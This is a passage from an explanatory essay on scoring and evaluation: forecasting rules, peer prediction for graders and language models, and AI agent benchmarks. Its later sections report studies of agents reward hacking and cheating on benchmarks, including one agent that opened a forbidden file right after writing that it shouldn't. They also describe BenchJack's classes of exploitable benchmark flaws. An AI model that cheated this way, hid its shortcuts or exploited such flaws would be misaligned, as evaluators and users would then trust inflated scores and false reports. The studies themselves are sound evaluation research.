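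A forecaster who does worse than the market can still have information that market prices don't reflect. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did worse than market prices on its own, but combining its forecasts with those prices did better than the prices alone. A contest that ranks each forecaster separately gives no credit for this added information.

### Training a model with a proper rule

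All proper rules reward the same report, the forecaster's true belief, but a developer's choice of rule for training a forecaster still matters because the rules penalize mistakes differently. If an event happens after a forecast of 10 percent, the Brier penalty is 0.81, and after a forecast of 1 percent it is 0.98. Under the logarithmic score, another proper rule, the same increase in overconfidence doubles the penalty from 2.3 to 4.6.

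In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, each under a different proper scoring rule. Each version was trained on 7,076 questions about news events whose outcomes were already known. It made eight forecasts per question, and training made it more likely to produce forecasts like those that scored above the average of the eight. The researchers tested each version on 965 new questions. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

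| Training rule | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasting training | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8), which stresses low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8), which stresses those near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

Every rule helped, and the choice among the first four made little difference to accuracy. The model trained on the Brier score initially did very slightly better on that score. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times with each of the top two rules, the logarithmic rule came out slightly ahead, at 0.1651 against 0.1662, and kept its advantage in calibration. Beta(8,8) probably did worst because it gives nearly the same score to forecasts of 1 percent and 10 percent, so the model learns little about unlikely events.

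Outcomes are also a noisy training signal. An event with a 70 percent chance fails to happen 30 percent of the time, and when it does, training pushes a model that forecast it correctly away from the right probability. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better results from training on the prices of busy markets instead of final outcomes. Prices are also available immediately. But a model trained to match the market will also learn the market's mistakes, and the training doesn't reward it for forecasting better than the market.

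### Waiting for the answer

An outcome is hard to fake, but the evaluator has to wait for it. A new system has to wait 50 days to appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard. Backtests give immediate results, but developers now release models soon after their training data ends, which leaves few past events for a fair test. Tao and colleagues' method of recording the evidence in advance solves leakage, but evaluators still have to wait for each new set of questions to settle.

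Small differences in skill take many questions to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an evaluator needs about 350 settled questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting a forecaster's true advantage of 0.02 over the market. An advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* announces a contest with roughly 35 questions, which settle by the end of 2027, and $10,000 for the best forecasters. By the same calculation, a forecaster with a true advantage of 0.02 would score worse than the market on 35 such questions about one time in five.

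Some forecasters can improve their scores by causing the outcome they predict. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who honestly reports a probability p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which falls to zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to. Suppose a manager thinks her project has a 60 percent chance of finishing on time. If she reports 60 percent, her expected penalty is 0.24, but she can get a perfect score by reporting zero and deliberately missing the deadline. Evaluators should therefore avoid scoring people on events they control, or make sure those people gain more from a good outcome than from an accurate forecast.

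Publishing a forecast can also influence the event. A comment on *Superforecasters learning to choose easier questions* quotes a history of American election betting by Rhode and Strumpf, in which early twentieth-century newspapers accused partisans of manipulating the odds to make their candidate look like the winner. These bettors would have been willing to lose money on a false forecast if it won votes, and a proper scoring rule can't prevent that unless they care more about the penalty than about the election.

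Contests are also limited to questions whose answers will be known in time to score them. Tao and colleagues used only questions due to close within 14 days, and Paleka and colleagues warn that skill at short-range forecasts may not carry over to long-range ones. Someone deciding where to build a port needs a forecast of sea levels in 2060, but no contest can score such forecasts in time to show which forecaster to believe. Other judgments, such as whether an essay is good, never have an outcome to score them against.

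## Ratings and peer review without an answer key

Students in large courses often grade each other's essays, and shoppers and journal editors rely on other people's reviews. Nobody has an answer key for these judgements, so the evaluator can only compare them with one another. Here the graders and reviewers are the ones being scored, and genuine performance means reading carefully and reporting honestly.

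The obvious metric, rewarding two graders when they agree, lets them score perfectly by calling every essay good without reading any. It can also lead someone who did the work to withhold an honest report. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) give the example of a buyer who has a bad experience with an eBay seller whose record is excellent. She still expects the next buyer to be happy, so if she is rewarded for agreeing with that buyer, she will hide her complaint.

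### Using one report to predict another

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's solution, which they call peer prediction, is to treat each report as a forecast of somebody else's. In their example, half of all products are good and half are poor. A buyer has a good experience with 85 percent of the good products and 45 percent of the poor ones. The method has three steps:

1. A buyer reports whether her own experience was good or bad.
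2. The system uses her report to work out how likely another buyer is to report a good experience. The answer is 71 percent if she said "good" and 54 percent if she said "bad".
3. The system scores this forecast against what the other buyer reports, using a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.

A buyer who had a bad experience still thinks the other buyer probably had a good one, so rewarding her for agreeing with the other buyer would tempt her to lie. Peer prediction instead uses her rating to forecast the other buyer's rating, and scores her on that forecast. If she falsely reports "good", the forecast gives a 71 percent chance that the other buyer will report "good", when the correct figure is 54 percent. The table shows her expected Brier penalty.

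| Her experience | If she reports "good" | If she reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.205 | 0.236 |
| Bad | 0.280 | 0.249 |

Honesty is best in both rows if the other buyer is honest too. The buyer doesn't have to calculate anything, but she has to trust the system to calculate the scores correctly. As in forecasting contests, the evaluator can scale up the scores to make them worth the effort.

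The method works only if different experiences lead to different forecasts. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for research in economic theory, describes a failed attempt to design a scheme for honest grading. The score didn't depend on what the grader had observed, so a grader who always gave the same grade did at least as well as an honest one.

The evaluator also has to know what share of products are good, and how often buyers like the good ones and the bad ones. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser suggest estimating these rates from past ratings, but a new website has no past ratings.

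### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a method that doesn't require this knowledge. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how other people will answer it. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever padded an expense claim. Respondents typically predict that 20 percent will say yes, but 30 percent do. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, so "yes" scores ln(30/20), or 0.41, and "no" scores ln(70/80), or −0.13. A second part of each respondent's score rewards accurate predictions.

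People score higher by answering honestly because their own experience is a clue about everyone else's. Someone who has padded a claim will tend to think padding is more common than other people realise, so they will expect "yes" to be a more common answer than people predict. Someone who never has will expect the same of "no".

There is some evidence that the serum works. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested it by asking people which items they recognised in a list of brand names and scientific terms, a third of them invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to know the invented items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. In a study by John, Loewenstein and Prelec, psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the serum determined their rewards. That suggests greater honesty, although nobody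 could check the answers.

The serum's guarantee requires a very large number of respondents for each question, but an essay may have only three graders. A later version is designed for small groups, but Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that it pays the most when everybody gives the same answer regardless of what they saw.

### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

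Dasgupta and Ghosh's method relies on graders usually grading several essays. When two graders grade the same essay, each one's reward is 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't, minus the rate at which they would agree by chance. The evaluator estimates that rate from other essays that only one of them graded.

Suppose the first grader called three of her four other essays good and the second called two of his four good. If they answered at random with those frequencies, both would say "good" with probability 0.75 × 0.5 and both would say "bad" with probability 0.25 × 0.5, so they would agree with probability 0.5. Each scores 0.5 if they agree on the shared essay and −0.5 if they disagree.

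Suppose half of all essays are good and a grader who reads an essay judges it correctly 90 percent of the time. Two readers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The table shows the average reward for each pair of strategies.

| First grader | Second grader | Agreement | Expected by chance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Reads | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
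| Always says "good" | Always says "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reads | Always says "good" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Blind agreement earns nothing, because graders who always say "good" would agree on any essay. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest grading is an equilibrium, meaning that no grader can gain by changing strategy alone. It also rewards every grader at least as well as any other equilibrium in their model.

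One weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that a careful grader with a lazy partner also earns nothing. Rewards also shrink when answers are predictable. If 98 percent of essays are good, two careful graders earn only about 0.025 points per essay. If reading an essay takes $2 worth of effort, each point has to be worth at least $6.25 when half of the essays are good, but about $80 when 98 percent are.

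### Agreeing on something else

The central objection to all these methods is that graders can coordinate on something other than quality. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) note in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that a student can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical errors at a glance. Suppose half of the essays are long, length has nothing to do with quality, and every grader calls the long ones good. Any two graders then agree on every essay, while by chance they would agree on only half. They earn 0.5 each, more than the 0.32 they would earn by reading the essays.

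Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof assumes that graders can learn about an essay only by reading it, so it doesn't cover this case. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that the problem is general. For any method that uses only graders' reports and works without advance knowledge of how their observations are related, there are situations in which all the graders would be better off coordinating on a cue that takes little effort to check than grading honestly. Such a method relies on the pattern of agreement in the reports, which could come from either the quality of the essays or their length.

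One reply is that strangers who can't talk to each other may coordinate on honesty because it seems the most natural choice. Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, design payments to strengthen that tendency, but the evaluator again has to know how graders' observations are distributed. Another reply is to add a few trusted graders. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, even a small chance that a trusted person has graded each item makes careful honesty essentially the only equilibrium, and the evaluator doesn't need to know who the trusted people are.

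An evaluator who can guess what the shared cue is may be able to remove its effect. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) does this for online workers who are supposed to label data themselves but may copy the labels from a chatbot. The evaluator has a language model label the same items, then counts only the agreement between workers that these labels don't explain.

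Suppose a chatbot would call half of a set of posts offensive, and two workers copy its answers. They always agree, which would earn them 0.5 under the ordinary method. But when the evaluator looks separately at the posts the chatbot called offensive, both workers have called every one offensive, so perfect agreement is expected by chance and the reward is zero. Honest workers still earn something, because they tend to notice the same mistakes by the chatbot. The correction is only as good as the evaluator's guess of the chatbot's answers, so workers who used a chatbot with different habits would keep some of their unearned reward.

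### A test with Halloween sweets

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested whether people would coordinate in this way. They recruited American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, and told them a story about children collecting sweets at Halloween. The children visit one of two houses, each equally likely. One house gives M&M's 20 percent of the time and the other 70 percent. Otherwise, both give gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet, and a clown then pays the children based on what they all claim to have received.

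Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds. Players couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each player received $1 plus the average payment per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50. The researchers ran 103 or 104 games under each of four payment rules, all of which made honesty an equilibrium. In another 411 games, people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round.

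| Payment rule | Games ending with one answer from everyone | Games ending with everyone truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming M&M's together pays most | 46% claimed M&M's | 5% or less |
| Either shared claim pays the same | 36% claimed gummy bears | under 4% |
| A shared claim isn't an equilibrium | none | none |
| A shared claim pays much less than honesty | under 2% | none |

Under the first rule, everyone got $1.50 a round by claiming M&M's, compared with an average of $0.91 for honesty. Under the second, players seem to have chosen gummy bears because they were slightly more common, and some said so in a survey afterwards. The third and fourth rules stopped most groups from settling on one answer but didn't make them honest. Many players chose almost at random, perhaps because the rules were complicated.

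With flat pay, two thirds of players told the truth in every round, compared with about 15 to 20 percent under the first, third and fourth rules. Comparing individuals is fairer than comparing the percentages in the table, where a game counts as truthful only if the whole group is honest. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, concludes that peer prediction made things worse in this experiment by rewarding people for coordinating on false answers.

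But honesty took no effort in this game, since players only had to look at their sweet. Flat pay may work much less well when honesty means reading a ten-page essay, and Gao, Mao and colleagues say that peer prediction may suit tasks where telling the truth takes much more effort than acting strategically. The players also stayed in the same group throughout, which made it easier to coordinate. And the experiment used a method that is older than Dasgupta and Ghosh's and can reward blind agreement well. The experiment shows that people will find a profitable way to coordinate when there is one, but it doesn't show how often graders would find a subtler cue such as length.

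### Checking some of the answers

A teacher can mark a few of the essays personally and compare the results with the students' grades. Like surprise vehicle tests, such spot checks work if the graders can't tell which essays the teacher will check. Skipping the reading doesn't pay if

probability of a check × penalty > effort saved.

If reading an essay takes $2 worth of effort and the teacher checks one in ten, the penalty has to be more than $20.

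This assumes that a check always exposes a lazy grader and never penalises a careful one. Suppose a guess is right half the time and a careful grader is wrong 10 percent of the time. Reading the essay reduces the chance of failing a check by only 40 percentage points, so if one essay in ten is checked, the penalty has to be more than $2/(0.1 × 0.4), or $50. Careful graders would also pay that penalty on 1 percent of essays, an average of 50 cents per essay.

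Evaluators often can't impose such penalties because, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spot Check Equivalence*, most real payments can't go below zero. The evaluator can instead pay a bonus for passing a check, but the same arithmetic applies. If the largest bonus is $20, the teacher has to check at least one essay in four, since 0.25 × 0.4 × $20 = $2. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider random checking very wasteful at the scale needed to motivate graders.

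### Are checks better on their own?

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argue that a teacher who can check some essays should give graders a flat reward for the rest rather than use peer prediction. For every peer-prediction method they knew of that fits their conditions, they prove that adding it to spot checks never reduces the checking needed to make honest grading the best outcome for everyone, and can increase it.

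Suppose a point under Dasgupta and Ghosh's method is worth $20, reading an essay takes $2 worth of effort, and the teacher's own marks are always right. On checked essays, the teacher's mark replaces the other grader's. A careful grader then earns 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 points, or $8, and one who judges by length earns nothing.

If graders get flat pay for unchecked essays, reading is worthwhile when the probability of a check, p, satisfies 8p ≥ 2. The teacher therefore has to check at least 25 percent of essays, and reading is then a grader's best choice whatever the other graders do.

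With peer prediction for unchecked essays, graders who all go by length earn $10 on each of those, while graders who all read earn $6.40. For honest grading to be at least as good for them overall, the teacher needs

8p + 6.4(1 − p) − 2 ≥ 10(1 − p),

so p has to be at least 48 percent. Even then, a group that has settled on length may stay there, because a grader who starts reading alone loses the $10. Making it worthwhile for one person to break away would take 8p − 2 ≥ 10(1 − p), or checks on 67 percent of essays.

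Peer prediction rewards people for doing what the group does, so it encourages honesty if the group is honest and discourages it if the group isn't. A flat payment does neither. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that a system of this kind worked well in a large class over three years.

Xu and colleagues reply that peer prediction can still motivate effort well. They cite simulations by Zhang and Schoenebeck in which graders choose how hard to work, not just whether to read. When graders were already working fairly hard, peer-prediction scores responded to changes in effort about as strongly as scores based on checking 20 percent of the tasks. On this view, peer prediction could save an evaluator the cost of many expert answers.

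The two sides largely answer different questions. Xu and colleagues assume that graders report what they observe, and ask how little payment a metric needs to get them to work harder. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown ask what happens if graders find an easier way to agree. They count only the number of spot checks, not the money paid to graders. In a class where students know each other and can discuss how to grade, the second question matters more, and spot checks are the safer choice. Peer prediction is more attractive when graders are strangers and expert answers are very expensive or don't exist.

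### Scoring language models against each other

Developers face this problem when an AI model answers questions that are too hard for them to check. They often ask another model to judge the answers, but a strong model may be able to fool a weaker judge. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction instead. A small language model, called the expert, estimates the probability that one model would give its particular answer, first without seeing another model's answer and then after seeing it. The second model's score is

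ln(probability after seeing its answer) − ln(probability before).

If one participant's answer raises the probability the expert assigns to another's answer from 1 percent to 4 percent, the first participant scores ln 4, or about 1.39. If it lowers the probability from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the score is about −0.69. The expert doesn't have to know which answer is right, only whether one helps to predict the other. The idea is that a well-informed, honest answer better predicts what others will answer, including their likely mistakes.

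To test this as a training method, Qiu and colleagues first trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using 120,000 pairs of answers and no answer key. The questions came from a set of about 37,000 on subjects from mathematics to law. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters.

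The researchers also tested how well the scores distinguish honest models from ones instructed to deceive. Model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap grew, and still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the size of the expert. However, it takes more computing. One run through the questions takes 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 10 to 30 for a model judge.

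These results are promising, but the theory behind them covers a model that deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. In the training experiment, only one of the four Llama copies that supplied answers had instructions to deceive. If most of the models gave the same deceptive answer, each one's answer would help predict the others', and an honest model could score lowest. This is a danger when models share training data or come from the same developer.

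Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a simpler test that needs no probabilities. They show a language model two responses, such as two summaries, and ask whether both came from the same source document. The score is the share of same-source pairs that the model labels correctly plus the share of different-source pairs that it labels correctly, minus 1. If those shares are 80 and 75 percent, the score is 0.55. Always answering "same source" gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, as blind agreement does in Dasgupta and Ghosh's method.

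Distorting a summary can't increase the information it shares with an honest summary of the same document, so distortion tends to lower a score based on shared information. Robertson and Koyejo tested this kind of score by altering responses in ways meant to fool the evaluator. They measured how often it ranked a pair of faithful responses above a pair containing a bad one. The rate was between 0.70 and 0.77, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for asking a model to judge quality and 0.5 for guessing.

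The guarantee covers only changes a model makes to its response on its own. Robertson and Koyejo warn that the method can fail if models add shared material that is of no use to the reader. For example, two models that both copied a document's reference number into their summaries would be easy to match even if the summaries were otherwise poor.

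## Benchmarks for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can act on a computer. It runs commands, edits files or browses the web, and uses the results to choose its next action until the task is finished. Developers compare agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Automatic tests usually do the scoring, so the evaluator doesn't have to wait for events or rely on graders' opinions. But the agent often works on the same computer that runs the tests.

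### How a shortcut earns the same score

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks from real software projects. In each task, the agent gets a project's code and a user's report of a fault, and edits the code to fix it. The task counts as solved if the edited code passes a set of tests. The agent's score is the percentage of tasks solved.

A passed test counts the same however the agent passed it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, give the example of IQuest-Coder-V1, a model whose developers reported a benchmark score of 81.4 percent. It had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the official fixes in the projects' stored history. Without those, it would have scored about 61 percent. Tests can also pass bad work done in good faith. When OpenAI audited a sample of the benchmark's tasks, more than half had tests that could accept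 a wrong solution.

Developers also use tests like these to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The American standards agency NIST explains that developers have to design the tasks carefully, or the model may learn an unintended solution that scores well, which AI researchers call reward hacking.

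During training, shortcuts spread fastest on tasks that the model rarely completes honestly. Suppose a model works honestly in 99 percent of its attempts at a hard task and succeeds in 5 percent of those. In the remaining 1 percent, it uses a shortcut that always passes. If each round of training sets each approach's share of attempts to its share of the previous round's successes, the shortcut grows from 1 percent of attempts to 17, then 80, then 99 percent. If honest work succeeded 90 percent of the time, the shortcut would still account for less than 2 percent of attempts after three rounds.

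The models seem to understand what people want. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the research group's scoring code to get impossibly high scores, but disavowed such strategies when asked about them.

### The BenchJack audit

In May 2026, Wang, Li and their co-workers published BenchJack, a system that uses an AI coding agent to look for ways to cheat on a benchmark. The agent first reads the benchmark's code and maps every point where the scoring software handles something that the model being tested could change. It then checks the design against a list of known types of flaw. Finally, it writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. This program must follow the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model in a normal run.

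The list has eight classes of flaw, which fall into three broad groups:

- **Poor separation.** The candidate and the scoring software share an environment, the scoring software runs material from the candidate or trusts results that the candidate could have altered, or the candidate has more permissions than the task requires.
- **Answers within reach.** The candidate can find the reference solution among its files or on the internet.
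- **Weak checks.** The scoring software looks only for certain words, tests something easier than the task itself, or uses an AI judge that the candidate's text can sway.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, which cover areas such as programming, web browsing and office software. It got near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks. It scored less than 90 percent on the tenth, AgentBench, which mixes several kinds of task.

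The scores are stronger evidence than the number of flaws, since many of the flaws can't raise a score on their own. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and those that affected every task caused nearly all the score inflation. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks and solving each one honestly costs $2 in computing, or $1,000 in total. If finding a flaw that affects every task costs $100, cheating is cheaper than honest work. A flaw that affects only one task and costs $5 to find isn't worth finding, because solving that task honestly costs $2.

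Benchmark users often can't check for such problems themselves. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported its latest reviews of other organizations' benchmarks in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). It had verified one benchmark and judged three to be flawed, but could not judge four others because they came with too little information.

### Which tests can be repaired

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but when BenchJack searched again it usually found new ones. Only four of the repairs cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half.

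After up to three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10 percent of the tasks in each of AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro were still hackable, and none were in WebArena and OSWorld. These four benchmarks already kept the candidate fairly separate from the scoring software. Others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, remained highly vulnerable. If a candidate can alter the environment where scoring happens, blocking one method of hacking leaves many others, so the designers have to move the scoring somewhere the candidate can't reach.

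A result of zero means that BenchJack could no longer find an exploit. The attacker and the repairer were both built on Anthropic's Claude Code, so they may have missed the same exploits, and a stronger model might still find one. Such audits therefore need repeating as models improve. An audit takes less work than checking everything agents do for signs of cheating, and it can happen before anyone has relied on the scores. But it only shows that cheating is possible, because BenchJack was deliberately looking for exploits that an ordinary agent might never try.

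### Planting chances to cheat

*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents cheat when nobody has asked them to. It gives them ordinary assignments in ten categories of work, with an opportunity to cheat planted nearby. In one task, the agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken. The image file contains a pointer to another file with the coordinates. The agent is counted as cheating if it tries to open that file, but not if it only notices the pointer.

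The assignments mostly imply that the agent should work independently, for example by describing a job interview, and don't list what it mustn't do. Phan and colleagues argue that an explicit ban would test whether the agent follows instructions and would hint that somebody is checking.

The table shows how often five of the nine agents cheated, in percent. The last column gives all ten categories equal weight.

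| Agent | Research mathematics | Drawing competition | Professional work | Software | All ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 90 | 100 | 10 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90 | 0 | 55 | 0 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98 | 100 | 40 | 5 | 75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 100 | 55 | 15 | 78 |

Telling agents "Don't cheat!" or reminding them to work independently often reduced cheating a lot but didn't reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when reminded to work independently. Agents that suspected their honesty was being tested cheated about as often as the others. In one case, an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, was designing a protein when it found the location of a colleague's designs. It wrote that using them would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look, then opened the file in its next action.

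CheatBench often relies on an AI judge to decide what counts as cheating in each case. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a judge by giving agents specific ways to cheat and using software to record each attempt automatically. The agents play text games such as Wordle with access to a simulated file system. The researchers hide the solution in one file and, in some games, also plant a bug in the rules. In two-player games, an agent can read its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees.

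Twelve models each played sets of three games. The share of sets with at least one hack, averaged over the four kinds of opportunity, ranged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. In separate experiments on five models, Roth and colleagues varied the conditions:

- Most models hacked more as the games got harder, as the training example would suggest.
- Forbidding hacks reduced them but didn't eliminate them.
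- Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked less under pressure.
- Over ten games of Wordle with a continuous memory, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again.

Roth and colleagues also report how often each model won the games in which it didn't hack. This is better than counting hacked wins, but it can overstate the ability of a model that hacks when it is stuck. Suppose half of a model's games are easy, and without hacking it wins 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the hard ones. Its win rate would be 50 percent if it never hacked. If it hacks in four out of every five hard games, the remaining games are mostly easy, and it wins 77 percent of them. Counting each hacked game as a loss would avoid this, though the win rate would no longer measure ability alone.

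### What a cheating rate measures

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan began publishing its own measurements, covering 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rates ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings.

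Three agents appear in both sets of results. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated at a rate of 11 percent on CheatBench and 4.1 percent in Gray Swan's scenarios. The rates were 78 and 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7, and 75 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Opus 5.5 cheated much less than the other two on both tests, which is evidence of a difference between the models. The rates also depend on how tempting and how visible the opportunities to cheat are, and the ranking of Grok and Gemini differs between the tests.

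The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are almost level on CheatBench overall, but without the drawing competition Fable would be at 41 percent and Astra at 53. Each of the nine agents cheated in at least 52 percent of its attempts at the mathematics tasks, which prohibited opening an archive with a claimed proof. Since mathematicians normally look up earlier work, some agents may have misread the assignment. The wording of a task also matters. The instructions for a chess task in another study asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms, and cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues instead asked them to show their chess ability against other players.

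Even a low rate can mean frequent cheating in daily use. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the rate should be very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent cheats at 0.8 percent of opportunities, independently each time, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 opportunities is 55 percent. At a rate of 4.1 percent, the chance is over 98 percent. If cheating comes in streaks, as it did in the Wordle games, it will be concentrated in fewer sessions.

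It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. Phan and colleagues found that earlier models cheated less on matched tasks, even when they found an opportunity. But according to CyberScoop, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found no link between capability and cheating, and its researchers attributed cheating to training methods. Gray Swan's results fit the institute's view better, since some of the most capable models had the lowest cheating rates.

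Developers can train for a low cheating rate, as they can for any other metric. A model that learned to recognise planted files could have a cheating rate of zero and still cheat elsewhere, much as Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits only in laboratory tests. Phan and colleagues say that a low rate shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they planted.

Evaluators can also look for cheating in ordinary benchmark runs. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several ways of detecting it in programming tasks. An AI judge was very effective in clear cases, and extra tests hidden from the agent added little. Neither method helps much in ambiguous cases, where people would also disagree about what the task allowed.

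### When a score can't be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a score could rule out gaming completely. They call a score hackable if some change in behaviour would raise the expected score and lower the expected true value. Suppose an agent can do three things with a software fault:

| Behaviour | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|
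| Fix the fault | 1 | 1 |
| Hide the symptom | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the agent has to do the same thing on every task, this score is unhackable, because a higher score always comes with a higher true value. But an agent that can fix half of the faults and leave the rest alone averages 0.5 in both columns. If it switches to hiding every symptom, its score rises to 0.9 and the true value falls to 0.4. The only way to prevent this is to give hidden symptoms a score of exactly 0.4.

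Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can mix its behaviours in any proportion, a score is unhackable only if it ranks every mixture exactly as the true value does, or if it is the same whatever the agent does. If the agent can only choose from a finite list of behaviours, other unhackable scores always exist.

This standard is strict, and a hackable score can still be useful. In the example, an agent that can fix every fault would get the highest score by doing so. The danger is greater for an agent that can fix only half of them, because it would score higher by hiding symptoms than by doing its best honest work.

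### Does limited evaluation always cause neglect?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, go further and argue that reward hacking is unavoidable. They adapt the multitask model that Holmstrom and Milgrom applied to teachers. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort between several dimensions of quality, only some of which the evaluator scores. It behaves as if each dimension had a weight of

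- λr + (1 − λ)w, if it affects the score
- (1 − λ)w, if it doesn't.

Here w is the dimension's value to the evaluator, r is its weight in the score, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent follows the score rather than the evaluator's real goals. Unscored dimensions lose the most weight relative to their value, so the agent puts less effort into them than it should.

Suppose an agent has ten hours to make a program correct, which the tests measure, and easy to maintain, which they don't. The two matter equally, the quality of each is the square root of the hours spent on it, and r is 1. The best division is five hours each, which gives a total value of 4.47. If λ is 0.5, the agent spends eight hours on correctness and two on maintainability, and the total is 4.24, only 5 percent lower. If λ is 0.9, it spends almost all of its time on correctness, and the total is 23 percent lower than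 the best. So even if some neglect of maintainability is inevitable, it may be slight.

The proof also depends on more than the limited evaluation in the paper's title. Wang and Huang assume only that the score has fewer dimensions than quality does, and they call a single overall score the extreme case. But a single score equal to the total value of the program would make the agent divide its time perfectly. The axioms don't rule out such a score, though it may be very hard to produce. The neglect comes from a score that omits some part of quality or weights it wrongly.

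Fixed effort is a reasonable assumption for one run because computing time is limited, but developers can change the limit. If the agent in the example gets 30 hours instead of ten and λ is 0.5, it spends six hours on maintainability. That is less than the ideal 15, but more than the ideal for a ten-hour run. Unscored qualities therefore don't necessarily get worse as agents improve, even when evaluation is limited.

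Another assumption of the model is that an hour of effort improves only one dimension. Reading a program carefully might make the agent's changes both more correct and easier to maintain, just as studying raises both scores in Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example. Wang and Huang accept that such overlaps reduce neglect, but say that some will remain if the overlap is imperfect. The neglect could disappear if careful reading were also the easiest way to pass the tests.

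Their other main claim is that agents with more tools are harder to evaluate. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. With T tools, the number of dimensions is at least

T + αT(T − 1)/2,

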